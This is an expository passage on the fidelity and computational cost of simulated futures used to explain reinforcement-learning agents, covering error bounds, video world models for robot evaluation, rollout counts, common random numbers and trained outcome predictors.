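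The model might even return the state that the user asked about. The forward model predicts where the user's action would lead from that state, so the state is one that could have come before the predicted one. If the model returned it, the explanation would be that the agent takes the action in the same state where it did not.

This was less likely in Singh and colleagues' experiment because they trained each agent in a single unchanging layout, deliberately making it overspecialise so that it would fail when something moved. The reverse model was trained only on the original layout, so it tended to generate images of that layout. The agent had learned a successful route there, so the images probably showed states in which it would take the right action. If an agent were trained in many layouts, the reverse model could generate far more states, including ones in which the agent does something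 else.

Singh and colleagues evaluated their method by testing whether 70 people could work out what had changed in the environment. They do not report checking whether the policy picks the user's action in the generated state. This would be easy to check by giving the policy the generated image and seeing which action it chooses. Repeating this for many questions would show how often the explanation is true of the agent.

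If the generated state differed from the real one in several ways, a positive result would not show which difference caused it. For example, the image might contain the missing cow, place the agent one tile further left and give it an extra item. Running the policy with only one of these changed at a time would show which of them caused the result.

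## How far ahead can a simulated future be trusted?

If a simulation predicts that the monster would catch the agent in 12 runs out of 100, the user needs to know whether the real figure is close to 12. Fidelity is how closely a simulated future matches what would happen if the same policy ran in the real environment. The transition model of a toy grid can be exact, but a robot in a kitchen needs a learned model, whose errors tend to build up as the simulation runs.

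### Where errors come from

The most obvious source of error is the transition model. If it moves the monster too slowly, every set of rollouts will contain too few captures.

The simulation may also replace the policy with a smaller network that imitates it. Someone explaining a company's robot might not have access to the policy, or the policy might be too slow to run thousands of times. The explanation then describes the smaller network's behavior rather than the policy's.

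The classifiers that turn states into concepts can add errors to a perfect rollout. Suppose a classifier wrongly detects the monster in 1% of states. On a 15-step route that never goes near the monster, the user would still hear about it in about 14% of rollouts.

A foil can also lead into states that were rare in the transition model's training data. The transition model's errors there need a separate check because developers usually test a model on recordings of the agent's own behaviour, which contain few such states.

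| Source | Example on the grid | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | The simulated monster is too slow | Replay recorded actions in the model and compare the states |
| Stand-in policy | The imitator goes right where the agent goes up | Give both the same states and compare their actions |
| Classifiers | A tree counts as a wall | Compare the labels with a person's |
| Foil | The route crosses tiles with almost no training data | Carry out the altered actions for real |

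Many recent world models for robots generate video, and the classifier is often another AI model that judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge to score generated videos from 0 to 3, mainly on whether the task ended as it had in reality. Its scores exactly matched people's on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. Disagreement on about one video in eight could easily hide a small difference between two policies.

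*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) separated the judge's errors from the world model's. It ran the same action sequences in a physics simulator and in the world model, and scored the judge only on whether it described each video correctly. If a video shows a successful grasp, the judge is right to report one, even if the real grasp would have failed.

### How mistakes build up

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong. The chance that it gets all 50 steps right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of 50-step rollouts contain at least one error.

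The same reasoning limits how wrong a forecast can be. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest amount by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. It is then possible to pair simulated runs with real ones so that they agree at each step with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. The probability $P$ of any outcome within $h$ steps and the model's estimate $\hat P$ can therefore differ by at most

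$$|P-\hat P|\le 1-(1-\epsilon)^h$$

In percentage points, the limits are:

| Error per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 18.1 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 86.6 |
| 5% | 22.6 | 53.7 | 92.3 | Over 99.9 |

In the earlier example, the monster caught the agent on the fifth step in 12% of runs. With a 1% error per step, the true probability must be between about 7% and 17%. If the capture came on the fiftieth step, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to 52%. Running more rollouts would reduce the sampling noise but not this error.

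If the simulation also uses a stand-in policy that picks the wrong action in 2% of states, the chance that a 15-step rollout contains at least one error rises from 14% to about 36%.

For rewards, the standard result is the simulation lemma. After $t$ steps, the simulated and real distributions over states can differ by at most $t\epsilon$. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, the expected reward at that step can be off by at most $2r_{\max}t\epsilon$. Discounting these errors by $\gamma$ per step and adding them up gives

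$$\left|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\right|\le\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ is the policy's true value and $\hat V^{\pi}$ is its value in the model. Because of the square in the denominator, the limit grows faster than the horizon. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the agent look about five times further ahead, but raises the limit about 26-fold.

On the grid, with a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of up to 100 and an error of 1%, the lemma gives a limit of 760. This is useless, because two runs that each end with a reward of 100 or −100 can't differ by more than 200. The limit is so high because the lemma allows for a reward of 100 at every step, while the agent gets a reward only at the end. The 15-step limit from the table gives 0.14 × 200, or 28, which is still far more than the 0.2 difference between the Q-values of going up and going right.

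With a model this accurate, we can't be sure which route has the higher value. We can still be sure that going right is more dangerous in the first five steps, because the true risk is at least 7% on that route and at most 5% on the other. Large differences that appear early are the safest to report.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, extend this kind of bound to a policy that differs from the one that collected the model's training data. They use it to decide when an agent should learn from simulated experience. If $\eta$ is the policy's true return and $\hat\eta$ its return in the model, their bound simplifies to

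$$\eta\ge\hat\eta-\frac{2r_{\max}\,(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The term $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the states that the old policy visited, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. If a foil always goes right where the agent almost always goes up, $\epsilon_\pi$ is close to 1, its maximum, and the bound gives no guarantee.

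Janner and colleagues also derive a bound for short rollouts that start from real states. Taken literally, the bound is best when rollouts have zero steps, which would mean never using the model.

### Why the bounds can mislead

Models are often much more accurate in practice than worst-case bounds imply. Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on later policies without retraining. The error grew as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. When they put the measured growth into their bound, it justified short rollouts, which the worst-case version had not.

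They also tested rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, although shorter ones were better for training. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. When they replayed a 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread out and the regular hopping pattern faded. But the total rewards in the model and in the real environment were still highly correlated. The model could therefore have given a user a good estimate of how well the robot would do, even if it was wrong about where the robot's foot would be.

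Error bounds are derived by assuming that every error matters and that errors never cancel. Many errors are harmless, such as the wrong tree beside the path. The policy can correct others. If the model places the agent one tile too far left, a good policy may steer it back, so that the simulated run rejoins the real one.

Real errors can also be much larger than a developer would calculate from a model's test results. The bounds require a limit on the model's error that holds in every relevant state, but a test usually measures average error over familiar states. Suppose a model is perfect everywhere except beside the monster, where it is wrong half the time, and 2% of the test steps take place there. The average error is 1%, but a simulated route with three steps beside the monster, the steps the user most wants to know about, goes wrong 87.5% of the time.

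After its first mistake, the model also has to continue from a state that may never occur in reality. In *FutureWorlds*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the build-up of errors to a mismatch between training and use. A video model usually learns to predict the next frame from real earlier frames, but during a rollout it has to work from frames it generated itself. They therefore trained their model further on its own continuations, with higher rewards for those closer to the recordings. Across three robot data sets, its 32-frame predictions had a perceptual error 9% to 21% lower than the best rival's.

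How fast errors grow depends heavily on the model. Ma and colleagues compared generated robot videos with real recordings over 40 seconds. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls by 10 decibels when the squared pixel error grows tenfold. Between the first eight seconds and the last eight, SVD's squared error grew roughly fivefold, while Cosmos 2.5's grew by about a fifth. Giving a third model, Wan 2.1, a memory that always included the first frame cut its squared error by more than half in both periods.

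A realistic-looking video is poor evidence that the simulation predicts the future accurately. Ma and colleagues tested which automatic quality scores correlated with correct outcomes in 324,000 video segments they sampled from a public competition. A score for background consistency had a correlation of −0.45 with their outcome-based score, partly because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *World Model for Robot Learning* that a plausible video has limited value for decisions if it doesn't follow from the robot's actions.

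### Robots inside video models

Robotics researchers have good reason to measure a simulation's fidelity, because real tests are slow. Ma and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 2,500 robot runs took 100 hours of human work. Running the policy in a video model, which replaces camera images with generated ones, would be far more convenient. Researchers usually want to rank policies, but an explanation would use the same simulation.

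*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. It compares eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The simulation ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

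The researchers then used an image editor to change the scenes and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background would reduce it more, and having to handle an unfamiliar object would reduce it the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it was calculated from only a handful of points, one for each kind of change, so it is weaker evidence than the number of trials might suggest.

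The videos also showed how the policy failed, so a developer could learn more from them than from a success rate. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. When told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it left a pair of scissors inside. The researchers reproduced the last two failures with real props.

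The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score them. The model simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Several robot studies from 2026 report similar or higher correlations, including *PlayWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026):

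| Study | Comparison | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies on four tasks, with three batches of 20 scenes for each pair | 0.89 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies on the same 90 sessions | 0.98 |

The figure for *Physical Canvas* is an average over tasks. It was only 0.60 before the researchers also trained the model on the physical state of the scene. The gain from this training ranged from large for test tubes to minimal for a Rubik's Cube.

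These numbers are encouraging, but the correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in real runs and the model predicts 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is 20 percentage points too high. The measured success rates are uncertain too. For a policy that succeeds half the time, a rate measured over 20 real runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

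The highest figure in the table also comes from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* gave the model the recorded actions from each policy's session, so the policy never had to react to generated images. Those actions probably reveal part of the result, since a robot that goes back for a second grasp has usually missed the first. *OSCAR* (2026) also used recorded actions, for seven policies on 65 sessions. Its predictions were best when the model received the actions as a drawing of the robot's skeleton.

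When the policy reacts to the generated images, a wrong image can lead to a wrong action. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which tests three policies in five world models, points out that the same policy can take different actions in each world model. An explanation of a new situation has to let the policy react to generated images, because nobody has recorded the actions yet.

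Agreement also depends on which policies are tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the video model.

For explanations, the biggest gap in this evidence is that success rates are averages, while a user usually asks about one case. Suppose a robot attempts ten grasps and succeeds in the first five, but the model predicts success only in the last five. The predicted and real success rates are both 50%, yet every forecast is wrong. Developers of explanations should ask for case-by-case accuracy, because a correlation between success rates would not reveal these errors.

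### Why foils suffer most

Users often ask why a trained agent doesn't do something, so their questions tend to be about actions it seldom takes. In the earlier example, the user asks why the agent doesn't go four tiles right to the wall. Suppose the agent prefers to go up from every tile in the row, but explores enough to go right 1% of the time. In 100,000 runs from the starting tile, it would go right about 1,000 times from the first tile, 10 times from the second, and 0.1 times on average from the third. The model would have plenty of data on the first step of the user's route and essentially none on the last two. Early training would add some, because a new agent explores more.

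*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this shortage in MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's predicted reward with the true reward for every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the others.

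The model's error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the error grew steadily over horizons of five or ten steps. MuZero's search normally favours actions that have high probability under its policy. When He and colleagues removed this bias, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. The bias had kept the search where the model was fairly accurate, but simulating a foil deliberately takes the model outside that region.

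MuZero's model may be an unusually bad case. It is trained to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices, but not what the next state looks like. He et al. suggest that models trained to reconstruct observations might generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

Even a model that once had the right data can forget what it learned. Singh and colleagues, citing Jonathan Balloch's dissertation on how agents adapt to sudden changes, note that world models are more likely to forget dynamics that the policy doesn't need. An agent that has learned to avoid ice may end up with a model that no longer predicts slipping, so a user who asks why it doesn't cross the ice could see a simulation in which it crosses without slipping. Singh and colleagues suggest extra exploration during training, but this takes time and may be dangerous on a real robot.

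Robot models are also biased toward predicting success, because most of their training recordings show successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton. The instruction to the video model specified that the task should fail, but the model generated a successful lift with no visible flaw.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measures this optimism on 231 failures absent from the models' training data. The released version of Cosmos Policy, which predicts both a video and a score for how well the task will go, gave a favourable score to 71.4% of the failures and generated a video showing success for 58.0%. A repaired version reduced these figures to 28.1% and 45.0%. For failures caused by a tilted wrist, its scores became much more accurate, but 81.6% of its videos still showed success. With the repaired version, a user who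 trusted the video would therefore be misled more often than one who saw only the score.

Optimism of this kind is particularly harmful in a contrastive explanation. The model may correctly predict the flaws in the agent's own actions, which are familiar, but it fills in the user's alternative with the successes most common in its training data. If someone asks why a robot doesn't pick up a cup by the handle, the simulation may show that grip succeeding, which makes the robot's choice look like a mistake. A model that was too pessimistic about unfamiliar actions would make the robot's choice look better than it was. When both options are equally familiar, shared errors can partly cancel out. For example, Veo underestimated success rates but still ranked the policies correctly.

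*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of foils. The researchers changed where the gripper ended up in recorded robot movements, producing 160 altered movements across 54 tasks, and used six versions of video models to generate video of the results. Three people checked each video for physical defects, such as an object rising with a gripper that missed it. The table compares these defects with accuracy on unaltered recordings.

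| Model | PSNR on recorded actions (higher is better) | Videos with interaction defects under altered actions |
|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.2 | 48% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.7 | 54% |
| DreamDojo | 19.3 | 16% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.9 | 8% |
| DreamTrue before the repair | 22.7 | 48% |
| DreamTrue after the repair | 23.1 | 6% |

Before the repair, DreamTrue reproduced recorded actions more accurately than any of the four rival models, but almost half of its videos of altered actions had a defect. Tests on recorded actions alone would not have revealed this problem.

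To repair the model, Li and colleagues trained a judge model on 44,900 videos that people had checked for defects. They then had the model generate videos of altered actions and rewarded it when the judge detected no defects. In a separate test on simulated tasks, its predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model that often showed failed grasps as successful.

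The repaired model is probably wrong more often than the 6% in the table. Nobody carried out the altered movements, so the checkers could only decide whether a video was physically plausible. A video of the gripper missing a cup looks plausible even if the real gripper would have knocked the cup over. Li and colleagues also warn that their judge may reward an incorrect interaction when something blocks the camera's view.

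### Shorter forecasts and second opinions

The simplest remedy is to stop the simulation early. With an error of 1% per step, it can run for only five steps if the possible error in an outcome's probability is to stay below 5 percentage points. With an error of 0.1% per step, it can run for 51. A program can also start a new forecast from the agent's real state every few steps, so old mistakes don't carry over. Janner and colleagues used the same idea in training, replacing a few long rollouts with many short ones from real states.

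A short forecast can end before the events that would answer the user's question, though. In the grid example, the safe route reaches the goal on the fifteenth step, so a five-step forecast would show neither route reaching it. The program could add the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come, but the user would again have a number without knowing which events it stands for.

Another remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions. Janner and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of neural networks each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each network predicts a range of possible next states to account for chance in the environment. The networks' predictions also tend to differ where data are scarce, which reveals gaps in what they have learned. Suppose five models predict a capture risk of 11%, 12%, 12%, 12% and 13%. The risk then probably comes from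 chance in the environment. If they predict 2%, 5%, 12%, 30% and 45%, the average of 19% is of little use, and the user should see the range.

Janner and colleagues picked a network at random for every step, which suited training a policy. For an explanation, it seems better to use the same network for a whole rollout and compare the results at the end. Otherwise each rollout mixes predictions from different networks, and the user can't tell whether rollouts differ because the networks differ or by chance.

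Ensembles fail when all their members share a mistake. Five models trained on the same successful demonstrations could all wrongly show the milk carton rising. Their agreement would make the false answer look more certain, so an ensemble can't replace training data that contain failures. *ProWorld* added failed interactions from a physics simulator for this reason. *World Models Dream of Success* added 513 replays with altered actions in a set of kitchen tasks, including 262 verified failures.

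### Checking forecasts against events

A developer can also keep a record of forecasts and compare them with what happened. Suppose a system has predicted a capture risk of 12% on 200 occasions. If its forecasts are sound, about 24 captures should have followed, though normal chance variation could give anything from 15 to 33. Sixty captures would show that the forecasts are far too optimistic. The developer should make this comparison separately for each horizon, because a system whose forecasts are reliable five steps ahead can still be useless at fifty.

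This record contains no results for foils, since the agent never took those routes. To test predictions about foils, someone would have to make the agent carry out a sample of them, in a safe setting or an accurate simulator, and report the accuracy of those predictions separately. This may be impossible for dangerous foils, in which case a developer can only count how many similar cases were in the model's training data.

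The same kind of check can correct for an imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of real captures but also reports a capture in 10% of the runs without one. If it reports captures in 20% of the rollouts, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10), or about 12%. The error rates must be measured on generated rollouts, because a classifier that works well on real images may make more errors on generated ones. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* describes a check of its automated judge on 48 real robot episodes, so the judge may still be less accurate on generated ones.

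The explanation should include the results of these checks. For the user who asked about going right, it might read: "The monster would catch me in about 12 runs out of 100. Five models gave figures between 7 and 18. I have gone right from this tile about 1,000 times, but almost never from the third tile, so I can't predict what would happen beyond it." The last sentence matters most, because the system gives no forecast for the part of the foil it lacks data on. Sreedharan and colleagues' program does something similar when its vocabulary has no word for an obstacle.

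Uncertainty is harder to show in a video, because a guess can look as sharp as a well-supported prediction. A system could show several continuations side by side, or stop the video at the step where the models' predictions begin to diverge.

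## How much computation does a useful answer take?

Even with an accurate model, simulation takes computation and time. Comparing two policies on the grid over 15 steps takes 30 simulated steps if the program follows a single path for each policy. It can take more than half a million if the user wants to know each policy's risk to within one percentage point.

### The cost of one answer

The cost of an answer is roughly

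$$C=C_{\text{foil}}+p\,n\,h\,c$$

Here $p$ is the number of policies, $n$ the number of rollouts for each, $h$ the horizon and $c$ the computation needed for one step. A step includes choosing an action, predicting the next state and running the classifiers that label it. $C_{\text{foil}}$ is the computation needed to build the foil policy.

The cost of a step varies enormously. The table gives waiting times for two policies and 15 steps on one processor, with invented step costs:

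| Cost of a step | One path each | 740 rollouts each | 18,445 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds (a handwritten grid) | Under a millisecond | 0.2 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 10 milliseconds (a neural network) | 0.3 seconds | 3.7 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 1 second (a video model) | 30 seconds | 6.2 hours | 6.4 days |

Rollouts don't depend on each other, so 100 processors can finish the work almost 100 times faster. But the steps within a rollout have to happen in order, so the video model would still take 15 seconds even with unlimited hardware.

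Building the foil can take more computation than simulating it. In van der Waa and colleagues' method, a program learns the foil's bonuses from practice runs in the transition model. 1,000 practice runs of 49 steps would add 49,000 steps to the 22,200 needed for 740 rollouts of each policy. A foil written as program code doesn't need these practice runs.

Other precautions multiply the computation required. Checking an answer against five transition models takes five times as much. A system like AXIS, which averaged about five rounds of queries, also runs a language model in every round.

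### How many rollouts are enough?

Estimating a probability by counting simulated runs is known as statistical model checking. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, review ways of deciding how many runs to use. The simplest is Hoeffding's bound. For the estimate to lie within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

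$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), an error of at most 5 percentage points takes about 740 rollouts, and an error of at most 1 point takes 18,445. The number of rollouts doesn't depend on the size of the environment or the horizon, which affect only how much computation each rollout takes.

Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding's bound for probabilities because it requires more runs than necessary. They prefer the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the counts. It needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 1 percentage point and roughly 400 for 5 percentage points. Suppose the monster catches the agent in 12 out of 100 rollouts. Under Hoeffding's bound, the true risk could be as high as about 26%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 6% to 20%.

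Rare events require a separate minimum number of rollouts. An event with a probability of 1% has a $0.99^n$ chance of never appearing in $n$ rollouts, so seeing it at least once with 95% confidence takes about 300 rollouts. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, it takes about 3,000. By the same calculation, if 300 rollouts contain no capture, the user can be 95% confident that the simulated risk of capture is below 1%.

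Rare events can also make an average estimated from simulations unreliable. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, an unlikely path has a very large reward. The textbook 95% confidence interval, calculated from 500 runs, contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs never included that path.

Stopping the simulations as soon as the range looks narrow enough gives wrong ranges more often than the stated confidence allows, because a chance run of similar results can make the range look narrow too soon. Of the ten tools that let a user set the precision in advance, Budde and colleagues found that only two used a method with proven guarantees.

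An explanation that lists 20 outcomes needs more rollouts, because each estimate has its own chance of being wrong. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 keeps all 20 estimates within 5 points with 95% confidence, but raises the number of rollouts to 1,337. Estimating arrival times takes fewer rollouts. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for estimating rewards, about 740 are enough to estimate the chance of reaching the goal within any number of steps, with all the estimates accurate to 5 points at the same confidence.

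Many questions can be answered without a precise probability. If going up is known to be safe, a single capture after going right shows that right is more dangerous, and 24 rollouts have a 95% chance of including at least one capture. CEMA, the system for self-driving cars, only has to rank possible causes. Gyevnar and colleagues tested it with sets of 5 to 100 simulated worlds and found that small sets were enough. Running 18,445 rollouts also adds little if errors in the transition model could shift the answer by 14 percentage points, which a 1% error per step can do over 15 steps.

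### Giving both policies the same luck

For a contrastive question, a program can save rollouts by simulating the fact and the foil under the same chance events. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the results of one run of each policy. The variance of the difference, which determines how many pairs of runs the program needs, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance is zero for unrelated runs and positive if the two policies tend to have good and bad luck together.

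Suppose a flash flood ends 30% of runs whichever route the agent takes, and a trap on the user's route ends another 2%. The program has to estimate the 2-point difference with a standard error of 1 point. If floods occur independently in each run, this takes about 4,280 pairs of runs, one on each route, because a flood often ends one run of a pair and not the other. About 200 pairs are enough if the same floods occur in both runs, because the floods then don't affect the difference between them.

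Ng and Jordan (2013) use this idea in *PEGASUS* to search for good policies. Their program draws a list of random numbers for each run in advance, which the simulator uses instead of generating its own. The program tests every policy with the same lists. They note that most computer simulators can easily work this way, but a physical apparatus that researchers reset between runs cannot.

As with the taxi and the football match, sharing a random seed often isn't enough, because the two runs can end up using the same random numbers for different decisions. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for simulated epidemics by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and fixing which number each person uses at each time step. On the grid, one stream could decide whether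 the agent slips and another where the monster moves. An extra slip would then leave the monster's random numbers unchanged.

This alignment reduces the number of runs needed by less as the two futures diverge. In a simulated male circumcision programme against HIV, it cut the runs needed to estimate infections averted 24-fold over 5 years, 2.3-fold over 20 years and 1.4-fold over 50 years. In a simulation of preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, the reduction for maternal deaths was 38-fold when the treatment reached 10% of women but 3-fold when it reached 90%. For an agent, the reduction should therefore be largest when the foil changes one action and the horizon is short.

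Without the alignment, many of Klein and colleagues' HIV comparisons showed the programme causing infections, almost entirely because of noise. A single pair of unaligned rollouts could mislead a user in the same way. The user's route might look safer only because the monster happened to move away in that run.

### What a cheaper summary leaves out

Following one path instead of 740 reduces the computation for an answer by a factor of 740, but the answer then leaves out the monster. Cutting the horizon from 15 steps to 5 reduces the computation by only two thirds, and the forecast then ends before the agent reaches the goal by either route.

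For tasks with no natural end, Ng and Jordan give a formula for when to stop. With rewards of size $R_{\max}$ at most, the rewards after step $H$ can change the total by no more than $\epsilon/2$ if

$$H=\log_{\gamma}\frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{2R_{\max}}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of up to 100, keeping this error below 0.5 takes 162 steps. The formula limits the error only in the discounted total. An accident at step 200 may hardly affect the Q-value but still matter a great deal to the user.

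A program can also run many rollouts and condense them into a small tree, as in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021). The program makes, say, 1,000 copies of the current state and simulates one step for each. It then groups the copies by the action the policy would take next, and each group becomes a branch. Repeating this produces a tree whose nodes each show an action, the share of runs that reached it, the expected reward and the states that led there.

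One of their policies chose the order in which cities would start vaccinating during an epidemic. Its tree showed that the policy favoured cities where more people could still catch the disease, rather than beginning with the most heavily infected ones. This gave the vaccine time to work.

To keep the tree small, the program stops extending a branch that too few runs have reached. In the grid tests, the minimum was 250 runs out of 1,000, so a branch that 12% of runs followed would stop at its first action. Runs that have ended don't get a node either, so a capture would appear only as probability missing from the later nodes. Branches averaged about four actions, although the limit was ten.

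The program also merges some branches. If the policy would take an unusual action in a few runs, the program may move those runs to another branch and simulate that branch's action instead, so the tree describes a slightly different policy. To measure the effect, Mern and colleagues made the agent follow the tree to the end of a branch and then return to its original policy. On the grid, performance fell by 4.4% when moves succeeded 90% of the time, and not at all when they always succeeded. In the vaccine problem, it fell by 1.6%, compared with 23% for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the current state.

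A small loss of reward doesn't prove that the tree predicts the original policy well, because two policies can earn similar rewards with different actions. If the agent follows the tree instead, its actions will always match the tree, but then the developer has changed the agent to fit the explanation.

A policy graph doesn't require a simulator. A program records what the agent does, describes each state with readable statements like those of Hayes and Shah, and counts which actions the agent takes there and where they lead. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) note in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that earlier graphs could be used to answer only questions about immediate results, so their method lets the user add goals that the agent might be pursuing. A program calculates in advance the probability that the agent will reach each goal from each state, then looks up the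 answer when somebody asks.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, tested this on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. In one state, a cook was holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup, and the graph gave a 50.5% chance that the cook would serve it. When asked how, the program followed the most favourable transitions and returned a four-action plan that ended with the soup served. The plan did not show that the cook abandons the attempt about half the time and leaves the job to its partner. A second version of the answer samples several paths, including failures.

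The graph can't be used to answer questions about actions that nobody has observed. In that state, the recordings contained only three of the six possible actions, so a user would get no answer about the other three. Grouping states can also produce sequences that never happen. If two situations have the same description but lead to different futures, the graph may attach the beginning of one run to the end of another.

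### Training a predictor for each event

Instead of simulating when a user asks, a developer can train a predictor beforehand. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train predictors for what they call expected future outcomes:

$$O_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,o_h\mid\text{the agent takes }a\text{ in }s\,\right]$$

Here $o_h$ is a number recorded $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, if it follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. The number can be the reward, or 1 if a particular event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event, $O_h(s,a)$ is therefore the probability that it happens at that step. The method shows when rewards are expected, which the Q-value doesn't, because it adds up the discounted expected rewards for all future steps.

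A few hundred rollouts are enough to estimate any one probability to within 5 percentage points. This weakens Ruggeri and colleagues' argument that a limited set of rollouts captures only some of the possible futures. They also raise the familiar objections to single paths and to accumulating model errors.

To learn the probabilities, they use fixed-horizon learning, which keeps a separate table for each horizon. Let $F_h(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the event happens in the next $h$ steps. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the program updates

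$$F_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,F_h(s,a)+\alpha\left[o+F_{h-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the event happens on the current step and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take in $s'$. The ten-step forecast uses the nine-step forecast, which uses the eight-step one, and so on down to $F_0$, which is always zero. Subtracting one table from the next gives the forecast for a single step. If $F_9$ is 0.40 and $F_{10}$ is 0.75, the event has a 35% chance of happening on the tenth step.

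The agent can explore while it collects this experience, because $a'$ comes from the policy even when the agent takes a different action next. So the program can learn about actions that the policy would never choose. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the tables approach the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

One test of the method used a taxi that has to pick up a passenger and reach a destination before running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even the one in ten that fails because of traffic. With 10 units, the taxi usually goes straight to the passenger, with pickup most likely at step 4 or 5 and drop-off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it refuels first, between steps 4 and 12, then picks up the passenger at step 18 or later and arrives between steps 23 and 29. The two Q-values would not show this change of plan.

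With 10 units, the forecast also includes a chance of running out of fuel at step 10. A developer who thought this too risky could increase the penalty for running out to make the taxi more likely to refuel first.

Each forecast covers one event at one step, so it doesn't show which events occur together. Suppose refuelling and a successful drop-off each have a 50% probability. The taxi might succeed only when it refuels, or only when it doesn't, and the forecasts would be the same in both cases. Rollouts would distinguish these cases because each one is a complete sequence of events.

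### Small average errors and large worst cases

Ruggeri and colleagues knew the taxi's rules, so they could calculate the exact probabilities and compare them with the forecasts. The average errors were tiny. For drop-offs after actions that the policy did not choose, the mean squared error was 0.00011, which corresponds to a typical error of about one percentage point. The largest errors, averaged over ten training runs, were much bigger:

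| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

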